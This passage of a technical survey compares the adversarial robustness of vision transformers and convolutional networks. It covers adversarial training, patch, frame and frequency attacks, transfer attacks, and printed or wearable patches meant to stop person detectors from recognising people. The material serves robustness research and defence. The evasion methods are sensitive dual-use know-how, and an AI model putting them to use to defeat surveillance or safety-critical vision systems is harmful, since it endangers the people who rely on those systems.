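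Each obfuscation draws its settings at random from a fixed range, and the worst case is taken over three images, with no attacker searching for the worst settings against each model. The lack of a search probably explains why adversarial training has opposite effects on the two benchmarks. L∞ training at 4/255 lowered a network's accuracy on the obfuscations but raised UA2 in the 2023 experiments, where the attacker did search.

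### Colour

The 2023 suite's colour attack, HSV, converts the image to hue, saturation and brightness and runs PGD on those values, with some blurring so that neighbouring pixels change together. It is one of the eleven extra attacks, so the scores above do not include it.

Glitch is the core attack closest to a colour distortion. It greys out the image and shifts the colour channels apart, though it displaces colours more than it changes them. Under Glitch, the two large ConvNeXt-V2s kept 21.4% and 23.8% accuracy, DINOv2 17.7% and Swin-B 16.2%. The adversarially trained ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B were within one percentage point of each other. Among the three small networks, ResNet-50 kept 10% and ViT-S 0.5%. CNNs therefore look slightly better under Glitch, but the models were not matched.

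The transformer is ahead again when the distortion is fixed. ViT-B/8 had the best accuracy of all 38 models on the coloured-pattern obfuscation. The colour test by Aldahdooh and colleagues also involved no search. There is no comparison of a ViT and a CNN with the same training under an optimised recolouring of the image.

### Frequency, amplitude and phase

Any image is a sum of waves, from slow gradations of brightness to fine stripes. For one colour channel with M×N pixels, the discrete Fourier transform computes the wave with u cycles in one direction and v in the other as

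F(u, v) = Σ_m Σ_n x(m, n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

Each F(u, v) is a complex number. Its size is the amplitude, or strength, of a wave, and its angle is the phase, which sets where the crests lie. Changing amplitudes strengthens or weakens detail at particular scales. Changing phases moves the waves relative to one another, which can break up edges and outlines.

A circular shift of the image is the simplest phase change. Shifting the image by *a* pixels multiplies F(u, v) by e^(−2πiua/M), which has magnitude 1, so every amplitude stays the same. On an image 224 pixels wide, a one-pixel shift changes the phase of the lowest nonzero frequency by 1.6° and that of the highest by 180°. The networks redesigned to be shift-invariant are immune to this family of phase changes but have no special protection from others.

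Most attacks change pixels without controlling which frequencies they alter. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (2022) argues that this distorts comparisons between transformers and CNNs. Gradient attacks on pixels tend to change high frequencies, which may fool CNNs more easily, so an apparent advantage of transformers could come from the attack. The paper introduces an attack that can change amplitudes, phases and pixels, and can concentrate on chosen frequencies, to look for changes that hurt transformers more than CNNs. Finding such changes would not show that transformers are less robust overall, just as strong results against pixel attacks do not show that they are more robust.

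In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary Lp-bounded attacks, then filtered both the attacked and the clean images to keep only frequencies below a cutoff. They raised the cutoff step by step to see which frequencies caused the harm.

On CIFAR-10, four CNNs were almost equally accurate on clean and attacked images when only the lowest frequencies were kept. As higher frequencies were restored, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the damage is in the middle and high frequencies. But for ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy on clean and attacked images already differed by 10 to 20 points at the lowest frequencies, and accuracy on the attacked images started falling at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues found the same patterns on two other small-image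 datasets and with four attack methods.

The suggested defence of filtering out the harmful frequencies seems optimistic, because an attacker who knows about the filter can include it in the gradient computation and put the changes in the frequencies that remain.

The models aren't matched in size either. The transformers are base-size, while the CNNs include a ResNet-18, which is several times smaller. The attacks had the usual Lp limits, so the study shows where ordinary attacks place their harmful changes in each kind of network, but it doesn't measure which network would withstand an attack confined to one frequency band.

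The JPEG attack in ImageNet-UA changes an image's frequency values, with a limit on the change to each one, and has been tested on both families. It reduced the accuracy of the ordinary Swin-B, the ConvNeXt-V2s and ResNet-50 to 0.0%, so those results can't separate the two families. After L∞ adversarial training, ViT-B/16 kept 52.6% and ConvNeXt-B 39.0%. The choice of training can change accuracy by more than this 13.6-point gap, since a ResNet-50 kept 6.9% after L∞ training and 39.7% after L2 training.

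Chen and colleagues also found that adversarial training changes the frequencies at which CNNs are sensitive to attacks. In an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and Wide ResNet, accuracy on clean and attacked images began to differ at the low and middle frequencies, as it did in the ordinary transformers. A CNN can therefore become sensitive to low-frequency attacks through training alone, without attention.

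## Adversarially trained models facing attacks they were not trained on

An attack that defeats every network can't show which one is stronger. When Croce and Hein let the attacker place a patch anywhere, the accuracy of both the ordinary DeiT-S and ResNet-50 fell to near zero. Faint changes to the whole image can do the same. Bai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their ordinary DeiT-S and ResNet-50, using all 50,000 validation images. With an L∞ limit of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At 4/255, the usual limit for ImageNet, both had 0.0%.

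Adversarial training against small L∞ changes raises the accuracy of both transformers and convolutional networks under attack well above zero, including under some attacks that never appeared in training. Researchers can then compare how much accuracy each network keeps under patch or frame attacks. The comparison is also useful to defenders, who rarely know which attack to expect. But the results may not apply to ordinarily trained networks, which are more accurate on clean images and may have different weaknesses. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S from 76.8% to 66.5%.

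### ReLU, GELU and a nine-point gap

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

where the average runs over the training images. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training on the attacked images. Every step of the inner attack costs an extra pass forwards and backwards through the network, so ImageNet studies usually take only one to three. Bai and colleagues took one step, with ε = 4/255.

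Bai and colleagues couldn't adversarially train DeiT-S and ResNet-50 with the same recipe, so each network kept its own optimiser and augmentation. With its usual heavy augmentation, DeiT-S collapsed and kept only about 4% accuracy under a five-step PGD attack. They concluded that images both augmented and attacked were too hard to learn from. When they increased the augmentation strength gradually over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44%. Training it with the ResNet's recipe (SGD and no strong augmentation) was also stable, but lowered accuracy under a 100-step attack by 8.4 points. ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW and trained unstably with strong augmentation.

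One part of the transformer did help the CNN. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Activation function | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised ResNet-50's accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 points and left it 0.01 points above DeiT-S, a difference of five images out of 50,000. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU's changes smoothly, and Bai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the jump weakens adversarial training. DeiT-S's nine-point lead therefore came from its activation function, which either family can use, rather than from attention.

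Bai and colleagues didn't run their patch attack on the adversarially trained models because the ordinary versions were already reasonably robust to texture patches. Models that are equally robust to the attack used in training may not be equally robust to others.

### Seven networks under unseen attacks

Croce and Hein tested that directly on seven networks adversarially trained with an L∞ limit of 4/255. Four came from earlier work: a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S from Bai and colleagues, an XCiT-S from a 2022 thesis by Debenedetti, and a WideResNet from a 2020 study by Salman and colleagues. The WideResNet has wider layers and almost three times as many parameters as a ResNet-50. Croce and Hein trained the other three themselves: a ResNet-50 with GELU, a ConvNeXt-T, and a "modified" ResNet-50 with GELU, a non-overlapping stem and depth-wise convolution, in which each filter acts on one channel.

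Besides the L∞ attack, each network faced the L2 and L1 attacks, the 100-pixel attack, a 16×16 patch placed by the greedy search over 365 positions, and a two-pixel frame optimised for 100 steps from five starting points. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, on 1,000 images.

| Network | Patch | Frame | 100 pixels | L2 | L1 | L∞ (seen) | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, from Bai and colleagues | 14.5 | 19.7 | 5.7 | 15.6 | 3.1 | 36.7 | 68.2 |
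| ResNet-50, retrained | 16.3 | 24.3 | 6.6 | 19.2 | 3.9 | 36.7 | 68.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 16.4 | 19.7 | 5.1 | 20.2 | 4.1 | 38.2 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50, modified | 17.1 | 20.8 | 14.5 | 34.3 | 11.2 | 44.0 | 69.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 21.9 | 18.7 | 16.4 | 30.6 | 9.2 | 46.2 | 70.7 |
| DeiT-S | 21.4 | 25.8 | 24.5 | 40.1 | 21.7 | 35.6 | 66.4 |
| XCiT-S | 18.7 | 21.6 | 20.8 | 45.3 | 22.2 | 41.7 | 72.8 |

DeiT-S is the least accurate of the seven models under the L∞ attack, 10.6 points behind ConvNeXt-T, but it is much more accurate than every CNN under the L2, L1 and 100-pixel attacks. XCiT-S is more accurate than DeiT-S under L2 and about as accurate under L1.

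Croce and Hein attacked three architectures with patches in both ordinary and adversarially trained versions. The greedy search left all three ordinary models below 5% accuracy, with DeiT-S the lowest. With adversarial training, DeiT-S was the highest at 21.4%, followed by XCiT-S at 18.7% and the ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues at 14.5%. Training on faint changes to the whole image therefore helped the transformers against a strong, local change at least as much as it helped the ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-T, also a CNN, matches DeiT-S on patches but has the lowest accuracy of all on frames, so neither family leads on both.

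### Which gaps could be chance

With only 1,000 images, some of these differences are too small to interpret. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n images is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an accuracy of 20% on 1,000 images, this is

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000) = 0.0126

or about 1.3 points. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 1.3 × √2 = 1.8 points if the two errors are independent. A gap of less than about 3.5 points could then easily be chance.

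That threshold is cautious because the networks were probably tested on the same images, and networks tend to fail on the same hard ones. If two networks had different outcomes on 15% of the images, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.2 points. Croce and Hein don't report how often the outcomes differed, so the cautious threshold is safer.

On patches, DeiT-S leads the two ResNet-50s by 6.9 and 5.1 points, the WideResNet by 5.0 and the modified ResNet by 4.3. These leads all exceed 3.5 points, but its 2.7-point lead over XCiT-S and its 0.5-point deficit against ConvNeXt-T do not. ConvNeXt-T also clearly beats the two ResNet-50s, by 7.4 and 5.6 points, so the ResNets' weakness on patches doesn't extend to all CNNs.

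Under frame attacks, DeiT-S leads ConvNeXt-T by 7.1 points, but its 1.5-point lead over the retrained ResNet-50 is within the margin of error. Under L2, L1 and 100-pixel attacks, it leads every CNN by at least 5.8 points, well outside the margin of error.

Sampling error covers the choice of test images but not the variation between training runs, and each row describes a single trained network. That variation can matter a lot, since the two ResNet-50s have the same size and the same accuracy under the L∞ attack but differ by 4.6 points on frames, three times DeiT-S's lead over the better of them.

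### What else differs between the rows

The networks in this table were trained with different augmentation. DeiT-S was adversarially trained with RandAug, Mixup and CutMix, while its ResNet-50 counterpart had none of them. Croce and Hein also trained their three CNNs without heavy augmentation. In ordinary training, CutMix alone had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under texture patches by 29 points, so it could plausibly explain a lead of 5 to 7 points on optimised patches. An adversarially trained DeiT-S without CutMix would settle this, but the table doesn't include one.

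The training attacks also differ in their number of steps. Bai and colleagues used one step per image. Croce and Hein found that one-step training caused catastrophic overfitting in ConvNeXt-T and the modified ResNet, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its robustness to stronger ones. They therefore used up to two steps for ConvNeXt-T and up to three for the modified ResNet, and retrained the standard ResNet-50 with two steps to match ConvNeXt-T.

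Their three CNNs also started from normally trained networks, and Debenedetti had tuned the settings for XCiT-S extensively. The closest comparison in the table is therefore between the retrained ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, two CNNs trained with the same pipeline and number of steps. It shows a 5.6-point gain on patches and a 5.6-point loss on frames. No transformer in the table is as closely matched to a CNN.

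### Where patches work on an adversarially trained network

On the ordinary DeiT-S, patches aligned with one token reached a much higher loss than patches spread over four. This difference largely disappeared in the adversarially trained version, which had 24.7% accuracy under aligned patches and 22.5% under patches spread over four tokens.

Croce and Hein also mapped the loss that a patch could reach at each position. In all the adversarially trained networks, this loss was highest over the parts of the image that identify its class, such as the animal rather than the grass. The maps for ordinary networks showed no such pattern. This suggests that patches harm adversarially trained networks of both families mainly by overwriting the evidence for the correct label. The attention maps are consistent with this. The heads in the last layer of the ordinary DeiT-S mostly gave sparse maps that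 resembled one another, while the maps from the adversarially trained version covered different parts of the object.

These observations don't prove that more orderly attention makes the network robust to patches, and theory doesn't yet explain how it would. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved for a simplified two-layer transformer that moderate perturbations during training keep the attention weights almost uniform. No single token could then dominate, but DeiT-S concentrates its attention on objects, so their result doesn't describe it.

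### A small transformer that stayed weaker

Fu and colleagues found a less favourable result for transformers. They adversarially trained DeiT-Tiny and ResNet-18 with a fast single-step method and an L∞ limit of 4/255, then attacked both with Patch-Fool. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD, limit 2/255 | 1 token attacked | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
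| DeiT-Tiny | ordinary | 72.0 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-18 | ordinary | 71.8 | 0.0 | 12.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| DeiT-Tiny | adversarial | 66.4 | 41.8 | 22.5 | 6.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18 | adversarial | 60.1 | 37.2 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 6.1 | 2.7 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that DeiT-Tiny is still the more vulnerable network. Their main experiments used 2,500 images. If these experiments did too, the standard error at an accuracy near 23% is about 0.8 points for each network, and the one-point gap with one token attacked is within the error. With two tokens attacked, the gap of 5.3 points is more than six times its standard error, so DeiT-Tiny is clearly weaker, despite its higher clean accuracy and better resistance to PGD.

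The disagreement with Croce and Hein is smaller than it first appears, because adversarial training again helped the transformer more. It raised accuracy with one token attacked by 18.5 points for DeiT-Tiny and 10.8 points for ResNet-18, but DeiT-Tiny still did not overtake ResNet-18.

The difference in attacks is the most likely reason the rankings differ. Patch-Fool optimises at a single position per image, while the greedy search tries all 365. A better search over positions hurts ordinary ResNets far more than DeiTs, so a ResNet-18 attacked with Patch-Fool may look more robust than it is. Patch-Fool's attention loss also has no equivalent for a CNN.

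Model size and training recipe could also contribute. DeiT-Tiny is less than half the size of ResNet-18, while the DeiT-S and ResNet-50 that Croce and Hein compared are about equal in size. Fu and colleagues don't describe the augmentation they used in adversarial training, so their DeiT-Tiny may have lacked the CutMix that Bai and colleagues used for DeiT-S. The attacks also differ, as Croce and Hein tested only one patch, while Fu and colleagues found clear gaps only with two or more tokens. Running the greedy search on DeiT-Tiny and ResNet-18 would show how much of the difference comes from the attack.

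### Changing a ResNet one part at a time

The comparisons so far can't isolate the effect of a single architectural feature. Croce and Hein therefore repeated the conversion of a ResNet-50 into a ConvNeXt, this time with adversarial training at each step. They gave each version a short ordinary training run, then 16 epochs of single-step adversarial training. They tested L∞ and L2 attacks on 1,000 images, using L2 as a stand-in for unseen attacks. The table gives some of their results, in percent.

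| Version of the network | L∞ | L2 | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.1 | 16.7 | 60.7 |
| GELU | 29.6 | 13.6 | 61.8 |
| Depth-wise convolution and wider layers | 28.5 | 19.6 | 63.0 |
| Non-overlapping stem | 27.4 | 35.4 | 61.4 |
| Non-overlapping stem and GELU | 33.4 | 37.6 | 64.4 |
| All three changes | 35.0 | 38.2 | 64.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T without layer scale | 36.5 | 36.7 | 65.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9 | 29.5 | 65.2 |

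The stem alone more than doubled accuracy under the L2 attack but did not improve it under L∞. GELU alone added 1.5 points under L∞, which is within the error for 1,000 images. Together, the two changes added 5.3 points under L∞, much more than the sum of their separate effects. A component's effect can therefore depend on which others are present. It can also depend on training, as GELU added 9.1 points when Bai and colleagues trained the same architecture for 100 epochs.

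Layer scale, a learned factor that multiplies each channel of a block's output, added 1.4 points on L∞ but took away 7.2 on L2. A designer who optimises only for the attack used in training could easily choose it without noticing the loss.

Croce and Hein offered a conjecture about the stem. For an input with d values, the norms satisfy

‖x‖∞ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖x‖∞

so the fewer values there are, the closer an L2 limit is to an L∞ limit. For a 224×224 colour image, d is 150,528 and √d is about 388, which leaves a great deal of room between them. A non-overlapping stem reads the image in small separate squares, each with far fewer values, and training against L∞ changes might then carry over better to L2.

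### The stem, the starting point and the augmentation

Later work complicates that explanation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) replaces the non-overlapping stems of ViT and ConvNeXt with convolutional stems, which are a few layers of small overlapping filters. ViT-S gets four layers of 3×3 filters with stride 2, and ConvNeXt-T gets two. This increases the parameter count of ViT-S by 3.3% and that of ConvNeXt-T by 0.1%.

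They built up the training recipe in stages and measured accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 images, which gives a standard error of about one percentage point for the gap between two networks. Each cell gives accuracy under the L∞ attack used in training, then under the unseen L2 attack.

| Training recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
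| From scratch, random crops, 50 epochs | 37.1 / 28.9 | 37.6 / 40.2 | 31.8 / 35.5 | 34.4 / 39.2 |
| Starting from an ordinary trained model | 41.6 / 42.4 | 42.2 / 42.4 | 39.1 / 34.5 | 44.3 / 47.1 |
| With heavy augmentation as well | 46.5 / 38.1 | 47.5 / 47.8 | 39.2 / 37.3 | 44.0 / 47.1 |
| The same for 300 epochs | 48.6 / 38.0 | 49.5 / 48.4 | 44.0 / 37.5 | 48.1 / 50.4 |

At 300 epochs, the convolutional stem raised accuracy under the L2 attack by 10.4 points for ConvNeXt-T and 12.9 for ViT-S. The gains under the L∞ attack were smaller, at 0.9 and 4.1 points. Under the L1 attack, accuracy rose from 14.9% to 24.5% for ConvNeXt-T and from 15.1% to 26.7% for ViT-S. Since these stems process overlapping regions of the image, the gains can't come from dividing it into separate squares, or at least not entirely.

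The size of the stem's filters may matter. Singh and colleagues tried several stems for ConvNeXt-T, and those with 7×7 filters in the first layer improved accuracy under L2 attacks very little over the non-overlapping stem. Accuracy under L2 rose from 38.1% to 44.2% with 5×5 filters, and to 47.8% with 3×3 filters. A ResNet-50 has a 7×7 stem, so Croce and Hein's large gain may have come from removing the big filters. Singh and colleagues call the cause an open question.

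The training recipe mattered as much as the stem. Between the first and last rows, ViT-S gained 12.2 points on L∞ and ConvNeXt-T gained 11.5, with no change of architecture. Starting from a fully trained ordinary model also prevented the collapses that Bai and colleagues had run into, because heavy augmentation then worked from the first epoch. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k did not further improve L∞ robustness. The number of attack steps had a smaller effect, as using two steps instead of one gave ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem 1.1 more points on L∞ after 50 epochs.

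The ranking of the two families under L2 attacks depends on the stage. Without convolutional stems, ViT-S leads ConvNeXt-T by 6.6 points in the first row, trails it by 7.9 in the second and is level with it in the last two. The first two rows differ only in their starting weights.

The same instability appears when different groups train the same architecture. Singh and colleagues list networks from other sources, including a ConvNeXt-T by Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal and a ViT-S from EasyRobust, Alibaba's toolkit. The next table compares them, in percent. All have non-overlapping stems. The first row comes from 1,000 images and the others from 5,000.

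| Network | Trained by | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Croce and Hein | 46.2 | 30.6 | 9.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal | 44.4 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ViT-S | Bai and colleagues | 36.6 | 41.4 | 21.8 |
| ViT-S | EasyRobust | 39.2 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |

The ViT-S that Bai and colleagues trained is the DeiT-S in Croce and Hein's table of unseen attacks, where it beat every CNN under L2 and L1. The ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal beats it by 3.9 points on L2 and equals it on L1. The transformer clearly led the seven networks in that table, but a different recipe for the CNN was enough to remove its lead.

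At larger sizes, the transformer keeps an advantage on these attacks when both networks are trained with the same recipe. After 250 epochs with convolutional stems, ViT-B had a robust accuracy of 56.3% on L2 and 32.1% on L1, while ConvNeXt-B had 49.1% and 23.3%. ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points ahead on L∞, which is close to the margin of error. The two networks are similar in size, with 87 and 89 million parameters.

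### Does L2 robustness predict patch robustness?

Singh and colleagues tested only L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and their appendices contain no patch, rotation, warping or corruption experiments. How useful their findings are for these other attacks depends on whether the gains under L2 and L1 carry over.

An L2 attack with a limit of 2 can change four colour values by the full range if it changes nothing else, since √4 = 2. The L1 attack, with its limit of 75, can do this to 75 values. Both can therefore concentrate large changes in a small area, which an L∞ attack can't. But a 16×16 patch controls 768 values, so its L2 length can reach √768 ≈ 27.7, about fourteen times the L2 limit, and its L1 length can reach 768, about ten times the L1 limit.

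Croce and Hein's modified ResNet-50 differs from their retrained one mainly in its stem and depth-wise convolutions, and was trained with up to three attack steps instead of two. In their table of unseen attacks, its accuracy was 15.1 points higher against L2 attacks, 7.3 higher against L1 attacks and 7.9 higher against the 100-pixel attack. It was only 0.8 points higher against patches, which is well within the error, and 3.5 points lower against frames. ConvNeXt-T had lower L2 accuracy than the modified ResNet but was 4.8 points more accurate against patches.

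Across all seven networks, the rankings under L2 and patch attacks agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but for frames the correlation is only about 0.4. Seven networks are too few to trust these correlations, and much of the agreement on patches comes from the ResNets with the old stem, which rank last under both L2 and patch attacks. An L2 score looks like a poor substitute for running the patch attack when judging a change to a single component.

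The most interesting networks, the ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues, have not been tested against the patch, frame and rotation attacks. The patch and frame results above come from models of about 30 million parameters or fewer, apart from the WideResNet. Singh and colleagues' models are larger and much better matched, and they were trained with CutMix and Random Erasing, the two augmentations most like a patch attack. On ImageNet-UA, which includes distortions such as warps and snow, an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B scored within 3.5 points of each other. Singh and colleagues have released their models, so the greedy patch search, the frame attack and the rotation grid could be run on them without new training.

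## Patches carried from one model to another and into the physical world

Most of the attacks described so far used the weights of the network under test, and many produced a separate patch for each image. An attacker outside a laboratory often has to rely on a transfer attack, which is developed on a network they own, called the surrogate. They may also have to print a single patch that works on whatever the camera films.

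Transfer tests can show whether two networks share a weakness, which separate white-box tests can't, but they don't measure a network's worst case. A patch may fail on a new network because that network is robust, or just because the attacker tuned the patch to quirks of the surrogate network.

### One patch for every image and position

Patches optimised for a single image transfer poorly. When Gu and colleagues moved 16×16 patches to other images, the fooling rate was 2.1% for DeiT-small and 6.4% for DeiT-tiny. Patches 112 pixels wide, covering a quarter of the image, did a little better, reaching 13.4% on DeiT-small and 8.1% on ResNet-50, which was trained with the same recipe. Patches almost never fooled a network other than the one they were optimised for.

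To make a patch that works more widely, the attacker optimises it over many situations at once. This method, expectation over transformation, looks for the patch δ that maximises

average of L(f(A(x, δ, t)), y) over images x and transformations t

where A pastes the patch into image x, and t sets its position, size, angle or brightness.

Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, applied random placement to transformers, where shifting a finished patch by one pixel had made it useless. (This is a different Shao from the one who led the 2021 comparison under L∞ attacks.) A small network with five convolutional layers turns random noise into a patch. The program pastes the patch at a random position on an image, and the target network classifies the result. Training adjusts only the patch-making network, to raise the probability of a wrong label the attacker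 chose.

The table gives the share of correctly classified images that received the attacker's label, in percent.

| Patch width in pixels | Share of the image | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 | 8.2 | 69.6 | 64.3 | 96.8 |
| 80 | 12.8 | 97.1 | 88.7 | 99.6 |

Swin was the weakest at every size, although Gu and colleagues had found it about as robust as a CNN against one patch aligned with the token grid. Token size may explain the difference. A patch can have 256 positions relative to a grid of 16-pixel tokens but only 16 relative to Swin's 4-pixel grid, so one patch has to work in far fewer alignments. A 48-pixel patch that is off the grid in both directions completely covers four of a ViT's tokens and 121 of Swin's. Shao offers another explanation, that Swin's emphasis on low-level features makes it less robust.

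The experiment did not include a CNN. Shao cites work by Brown and colleagues in which a patch covering 10% of the image fooled a ResNet-50. That is about the same area, but the attack was different, so the figures can't be used to rank transformers and CNNs.

Shao printed patches on A4 paper with an office laser printer and photographed them next to objects with a phone, indoors and outdoors. The published photographs show the patch fooling ViT-B/16 at steep camera angles and when the paper was bent. Shao gives no success rate for these examples, so they show that a printed patch can work on a ViT but not how often. In digital tests, changing the patch's colours lowered its success rate on ViT-B/16 only slightly, from 91.6% to 90.9% and 90.7%. Shao also reports, without giving numbers, that patches made for one model work poorly on another.

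### Four ViTs that differ in pretraining

*Vision Transformers*, the September 2025 study of realistic patches, appears to be closer to a white-box test of each ViT than a transfer experiment. According to its method section, the researchers took a procedure that had worked on CNN person detectors, adapted its loss to classification and ran it for a different number of steps on each ViT. The patches were apparently new, not reused from CNNs. The study is easy to misread because its abstract describes patches designed for CNNs that carry over to ViTs, and its introduction mentions patches made on YOLOv5, a CNN that detects objects.

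The procedure adds creases like those in clothing, along with random rotation, scaling, brightness changes and noise. The researchers wanted a wearable patch but tested it only digitally.

All four models are ViT-B/16s. The researchers fine-tuned each on the same 20,000 images to distinguish pictures with people from pictures without, keeping the first eight of the twelve layers frozen. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with people that the model classified as containing no person once the patch was added.

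| Pretraining, as the study describes it | Accuracy without patch (%) | Success rate (%) | Optimisation steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 99.4 | 40.04 | 3,024 |
| ImageNet-1k, with labels | 99.4 | 66.40 | 4,015 |
| DINOv3, without labels | 94.2 | 65.17 | 5,328 |
| DINO on ImageNet-1k, without labels | 95.8 | 99.97 | 3,039 |

Results vary so widely within one transformer design that comparing a CNN with only one of these ViTs could lead to very different conclusions about the two families, depending on which ViT was chosen. Pretraining is the obvious explanation, though DINOv3 also changes parts of the architecture.

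The evidence is thin for the study's claim that the larger dataset produced the lowest rate. According to Google's description, the checkpoint in the second row was also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, and the attack on it ran for a third more steps. The DINOv3 success rate counts every miss, including those the patch did not cause, and in the fine-tuning test that model missed 31% of people with no patch present.

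The patches were also very large, starting at 128×128 pixels, a third of the image. The test resized them to between 30% and 60% of the image size. A plain grey square that big would hide many people. The researchers left a comparison with random noise for future work, so it isn't clear how much of any reported rate comes from the optimised pattern.

### Recoloured and regenerated images

Studies of transfer attacks on whole images have covered both families more evenly than studies of patches have. Some of these attacks recolour the photograph, while others regenerate it with a diffusion model, which produces images by removing noise step by step, and steer the result towards an error on the surrogate.

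*TRAIL* (2025) introduces an attack of the second kind, which adjusts the diffusion model's weights for each image, and compares it with seven earlier attacks on 1,000 images. The table gives error rates in percent. These include images that the target model misclassifies without an attack, so the first row is the baseline.

| Attack | Type | Made on ResNet-50, tested on ViT-B/32 | Made on ViT-B/32, tested on ResNet-50 | Made on ResNet-50, tested on ResNet-152 |
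|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| SAE | colour | 34.0 | 33.8 | 28.2 |
| ReColorAdv | colour | 22.7 | 25.2 | 33.0 |
| cAdv | colour | 35.1 | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| ColorFool | colour | 24.2 | 32.9 | 21.6 |
| Natural Color Fool | colour | 50.3 | 56.0 | 59.7 |
| ACA | diffusion | 59.3 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 44.9 | 61.2 | 80.7 |
| TRAIL | diffusion | 48.4 | 68.8 | 86.7 |

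For ACA and most of the colour attacks, the rate at which images made on the ViT fooled the ResNet was within about six points of the rate in the other direction. For DiffAttack and TRAIL, images made on the ViT fooled the ResNet 16 to 20 points more often than the reverse. With the baseline subtracted, ResNet-50 lost more accuracy than ViT-B/32 under seven of the eight attacks.

The last column suggests why. DiffAttack and TRAIL images made on ResNet-50 fool ResNet-152 more than 80% of the time, which suggests that much of what they exploit is specific to ResNets. Most of the colour attacks fool ResNet-152 and the ViT at more similar rates, which points to a weakness that both families share. Ordinary Lp-bounded noise also transfers unevenly. Benz and colleagues found that noise made on a CNN often fooled a ViT less than 20% of the time, while noise made on a ViT fooled CNNs more often.

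The ViT is still not robust. When the images were made on the ViT itself, its error rate was at least 70% for every attack in the table. Large models can also be vulnerable to images made on small ones. TRAIL images made on MobileNet-v2, a small CNN, raised the error of a large CLIP ViT from 30.6% to 69.0%.

*Natural Color Fool* (2022) divides a photograph into objects, gives each one colours that such objects have in real photographs, and keeps the combination that works best against the surrogate model. Images made on ResNet-18 raised the error rate from 13.3% to 53.0% on ViT-S and from 5.8% to 32.8% on DeiT-S, increases of 39.7 and 27.0 points. These two small ViTs have the same design, so the difference must come from training.

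Images made to fool ViT-S also fooled ResNet-18, a CNN, in 57.5% of cases, but fooled DeiT-S, another ViT, in only 25.9%. If the weakness came from attention, the attack should have carried over better to the ViT than to the CNN.

Testing a ConvNeXt helps to distinguish the behavior of older CNN designs from that of CNNs in general. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which introduced DiffAttack, included one among its surrogates and targets. The next table, from that paper, shows the accuracy remaining after the attack, in percent, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

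| Images made on | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Swin-B | ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.7 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 95.9 | 93.7 | 94.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.4 | 3.7 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 48.8 | 49.5 |
| ConvNeXt | 24.8 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 | 26.7 | 21.6 |
| Swin-B | 42.1 | 43.5 | 34.0 | 9.9 | 39.0 | 35.0 |

Under images made on ResNet-50, ConvNeXt kept nearly as much accuracy as the transformers and far more than VGG-19. Images made on ConvNeXt hurt Swin-B most, even more than the other CNNs. This was the most effective pairing across networks, and it joined a CNN and a transformer with similar designs in nearly everything except attention. ConvNeXt and Swin also have similar modern training recipes, and the paper used released models, so the shared weakness could come from the design or the recipe.

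### Patches against segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, for example as road, pavement or pedestrian. A patch can change the labels of distant pixels that it doesn't cover, a kind of damage that doesn't exist in classification.

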